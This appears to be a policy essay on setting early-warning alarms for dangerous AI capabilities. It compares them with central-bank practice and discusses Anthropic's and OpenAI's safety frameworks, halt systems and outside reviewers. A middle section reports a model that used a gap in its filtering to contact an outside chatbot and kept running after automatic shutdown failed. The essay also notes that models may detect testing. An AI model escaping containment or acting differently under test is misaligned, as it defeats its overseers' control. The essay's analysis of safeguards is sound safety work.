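IMF staff deferred to American regulators who had better data. METR found more worrying evidence inside Anthropic than the company had published. Outside reviewers need to see internal data and be free to publish their disagreements. They should choose some of what they examine, because a developer can mislead an honest reviewer by selecting the evidence. Their access to the next model shouldn't depend on whether the company liked their last report.

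### Deciding what to do before the alarm

Regulators can use the Basel III formula to work out roughly how much extra capital banks should hold at a given credit gap. Without a plan like this, people have to argue about whether an alarm is real and what to do about it at the same time, usually when acting has become harder.

A plan for responding to AI warnings would specify which reading counts as an alarm, what action follows, who has the authority to order it and by when. It would also state what evidence would end the action, because a commitment can become awkward when conditions change, as the Fed's 2020 promise on interest rates did. Staff should also rehearse the plan, because an untested safeguard may not work.

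### How early does the alarm have to sound?

Suppose that safeguards take 15 months to prepare. If the measured capability doubles every d months and preparation takes L months, the alarm has to sound at a level given by

danger level / alarm level = 2^(L/d)

If the capability doubles every 7 months, the alarm must sound when the danger level is still about 4.4 times the current level, or about 13 times if the capability doubles every 4 months.

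Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The table shows how much warning each choice of alarm gives.

| Trend used to set the alarm | Alarm level | Warning if the real doubling time is 7 months | Warning if it is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 36 hours | 15 months | 8.6 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 12 hours | 26 months | 15 months |

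If a developer relies on the slower trend but the faster one holds, it will finish its safeguards more than six months late. In the reverse case, it will finish about eleven months early. Even with perfect measurements, whether the warning comes in time depends on which trend the developer chooses.

The two mistakes are not equally harmful. Even if the developer puts the chance of the faster trend at only 20%, it should set the alarm at 12 hours when a month of danger without safeguards would do more than 7 times as much harm as a month of safeguards that aren't needed yet. That condition seems easy to meet when the danger is a biological weapon, but it may not be when the safeguard is a filter that mostly annoys legitimate users.

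Two further problems push the alarm level down. Testers may underestimate a model, and the capability may pass the alarm level just after a test. If the true capability is k times what the tests show, and up to m months pass between tests, the formula becomes

danger level / alarm level = k × 2^((L + m)/d)

With k at 2 and tests every three months, the alarm threshold must be about 1/12 of the danger level on the slower trend and 1/45 on the faster one. In the example, the faster-trend threshold is about 3.5 hours, which the best models had already passed by April 2026. A developer that believed these invented figures should already be preparing.

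A team that can't agree on how fast a capability is growing can instead calculate how fast it would have to grow for safeguards to be late. If the capability is now at a tenth of the danger level and safeguards take 15 months, they will be late if the capability doubles in less than about 4.5 months. The team then only has to decide whether it can rule out growth that fast. It probably can't, given METR's recent estimate that time horizons double every 3.5 months.

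Shortening the preparation time helps more than improving the forecast. If a developer does the slow but cheap work early, such as designing the safeguards and ordering equipment, and cuts the remaining preparation time to 7.5 months, the alarm can sound 2.1 times below the danger level under one trend and 3.7 times below it under the other, so the two trends lead to much more similar plans. This is a good reason to have an early alarm that starts the design work and a later one that starts the expensive construction.

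A developer can also slow down while it prepares, but a central bank can't pause the economy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. In the example, a developer that had wrongly trusted the slower trend could wait six months before going further. But Axios adds that nothing guarantees companies will take the time.

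### Anthropic's alarm in November 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

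Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate equals about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This also affects where every other alarm should be set. If dangerous abilities speed up as much as general progress, their doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5. An alarm meant to give 15 months' warning then has to be set a factor of about 19.5 below the danger level, instead of 4.4. If it is still set using the old trend, it gives only half the intended warning.

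*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage in Anthropic's document for investors before its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a safety report dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

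The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Acting on an expectation also makes sense here, because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over. The Fed staff waited for inflation data to confirm that shortages were lasting, and were late for the same reason.

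The statement is hard to score as a forecast, though, because Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence the company redacted. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom two days later. A prospectus is a strange place for the public to learn that a safety threshold has been crossed.

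Under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and reports on its progress, subject to outside review.

However, Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic now says that it has met the threshold as a company but its newest released model has not, so it is unclear whether November's statement means the review is required. A plan written with dated forecasts in mind would specify this in advance.

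Anthropic admits in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed or which safeguards will be enough. It suggests that it might be sensible to use earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter measures attached. That suggestion is in the July version, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

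### OpenAI's slowdown and its halt system

In August, OpenAI responded to an uncertain warning by slowing development of its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the company's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, along with preliminary evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. This may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models over such a risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

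Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets in advance some of the scores that count as warnings. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may reveal more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. IMF staff before 2008 did roughly the opposite by treating missing data as no reason to worry.

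An incident in September showed that a good alarm isn't enough to stop a model quickly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

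OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt system the company has since built, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. If the September incident happened again with the same delays, stopping the model would take about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours, and almost all of that time would be spent noticing the problem and acknowledging the alert. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so stopping the job in that kind of case should no longer require waiting for a human.

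OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It still treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

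A halt system can quickly contain a model that misbehaves on the company's own computers, but it can't recover a stolen copy or shorten the 15 months that another safeguard might need. OpenAI's fast response is now much more developed than its public plans for safeguards that take longer to put in place.

### What does the law add?

OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In both places, developers have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The harms that OpenAI's framework covers include single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A report on such an incident would help prevent the next one, but it would come too late to warn anyone of the harm it describes.

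The European code, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring a dated forecast. Signatories have to estimate when they will develop a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. OpenAI's public descriptions of its risk tiers give no dates. Neither the code nor California's law requires developers to publish regular comparisons of such estimates with what happened.

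The table compares the design with what developers and regulators had in place by early December 2026.

| Part | What exists | What is missing in public |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | Anthropic's internal forecasts, and estimates under the European code | Forecasts that outsiders can score |
| Archive | Old versions of Anthropic's policy and safety plans | Tests and forecasts as they stood on each date |
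| Yearly error report | Anthropic's promise to report missed safety goals | A comparison of forecasts with a simple trend |
| Varied indicators | Tests, expert attacks and incident monitoring at OpenAI | Evidence on how often they fail together |
| Severe scenarios | Descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen | Scenarios that test whether slow safeguards would be ready |
| Outside reviewers | METR at Anthropic, and a pilot at OpenAI | Access that doesn't depend on an invitation |
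| Agreed actions | OpenAI's halt system and Anthropic's list of measures | Alarm levels based on how long safeguards take |

The pilot began in November, when OpenAI let in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These are the right things to settle in advance, though they will only matter once a reviewer reaches a conclusion the company dislikes.

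The record of past errors is the weakest part. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency of Anthropic's risk reports and safety plans, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The Bank of England also reports on itself, but anyone can compare its old forecasts with official statistics.

### Some AI mistakes are permanent

The most obvious objection to applying lessons from central banks to AI is that central banks can correct their mistakes. The Bank of England gets a new inflation figure every month and can change interest rates at its next meeting. But a developer can't get back an AI model that someone has stolen and copied, and nobody can undo an epidemic.

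AI monitors can't learn where to set an alarm by waiting for disasters, but they can check their forecasts of more frequent events, such as test results, minor incidents and the completion of safeguards. Forecasts of when safeguards will be finished may be the most useful to check. A developer might find, for example, that safeguards planned to take 15 months usually take 21. If the capability being monitored doubles every four months, the alarm then has to go off at about 1/38 of the danger level, instead of 1/13, for the safeguards to be ready in time.

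The two fields also differ less than they seem to in whether harm can be undone. Higher interest rates brought British inflation down slowly, and prices did not return to their old level. A developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the developer's own servers. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a stronger reason for earlier alarms in particular areas, such as biology and model theft, than for AI risks in general.

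### Monitors don't control the response

The MPC can raise interest rates the same day it decides that inflation is too high, but METR can't stop a training run. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that most information about AI's risks has come from AI companies. Donations fund METR, but it depends on the companies it evaluates for access to their models.

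Developers control the response, but unlike a central bank raising rates, they can lose customers to a rival when they act. Anthropic once promised to hold back a model if its safeguards weren't good enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise is weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

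A joint slowdown could also create legal problems. TechSpot reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by publicly supporting a slowdown.

Bank supervision is a better comparison here than setting interest rates. American regulators could tell ten banks to raise capital in 2009 because the law gave them access to the banks' data and power over the banks. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until somebody has that authority, outside monitors can improve their warnings but can't make anyone act on them.

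### There are few past disasters, but tests can be rerun

People who monitor AI risk will find it much harder than economists did to estimate how often an alarm would catch a real danger, because they have no past AI catastrophes to test it on.

On the other hand, monitors can test a model before release and rerun the tests later, which central banks can't do with an economy. Monitors can also retest old models to estimate k in the alarm formula. Suppose a model could complete tasks of up to 5 hours in January, and up to 10 hours with the tools available in December. The January testers then underestimated by a factor of 2 what users could do with the model by the end of the year. If several old models give similar results, the monitors can build that factor into the next alarm.

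Rerunning a test can't show how criminals, defenders and governments will behave outside the laboratory, and a model may detect that it is being tested. AI monitors can therefore know far more than economists about what they measure but less about how it leads to harm.

### What does a false alarm cost?

Early alarms will often be wrong, and the people who bear the costs and delays will notice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's tighter research security required a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI had to stop many jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and assess each one before it resumed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring requires 20% extra computing power during development. With a fixed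 number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for everything else.

Delays can also harm people outside the company, for example if a model would have helped doctors or found security flaws before attackers did. Staff who have sat through several false alarms may ignore a real one. It is best to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal can justify extra tests and design work because they take relatively few resources, but stopping a large training run should usually require stronger evidence.

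The yearly report should include false alarms and the problems they caused, or monitors will have a reason to sound the alarm too often. An alarm can be correct even if no harm follows, since the safeguards may have prevented it. A developer can partly check whether an alarm was correct by removing the safeguards from a copy of the model in a sealed environment, giving it a harmless version of the dangerous task, and seeing whether it has the ability that set off the alarm.
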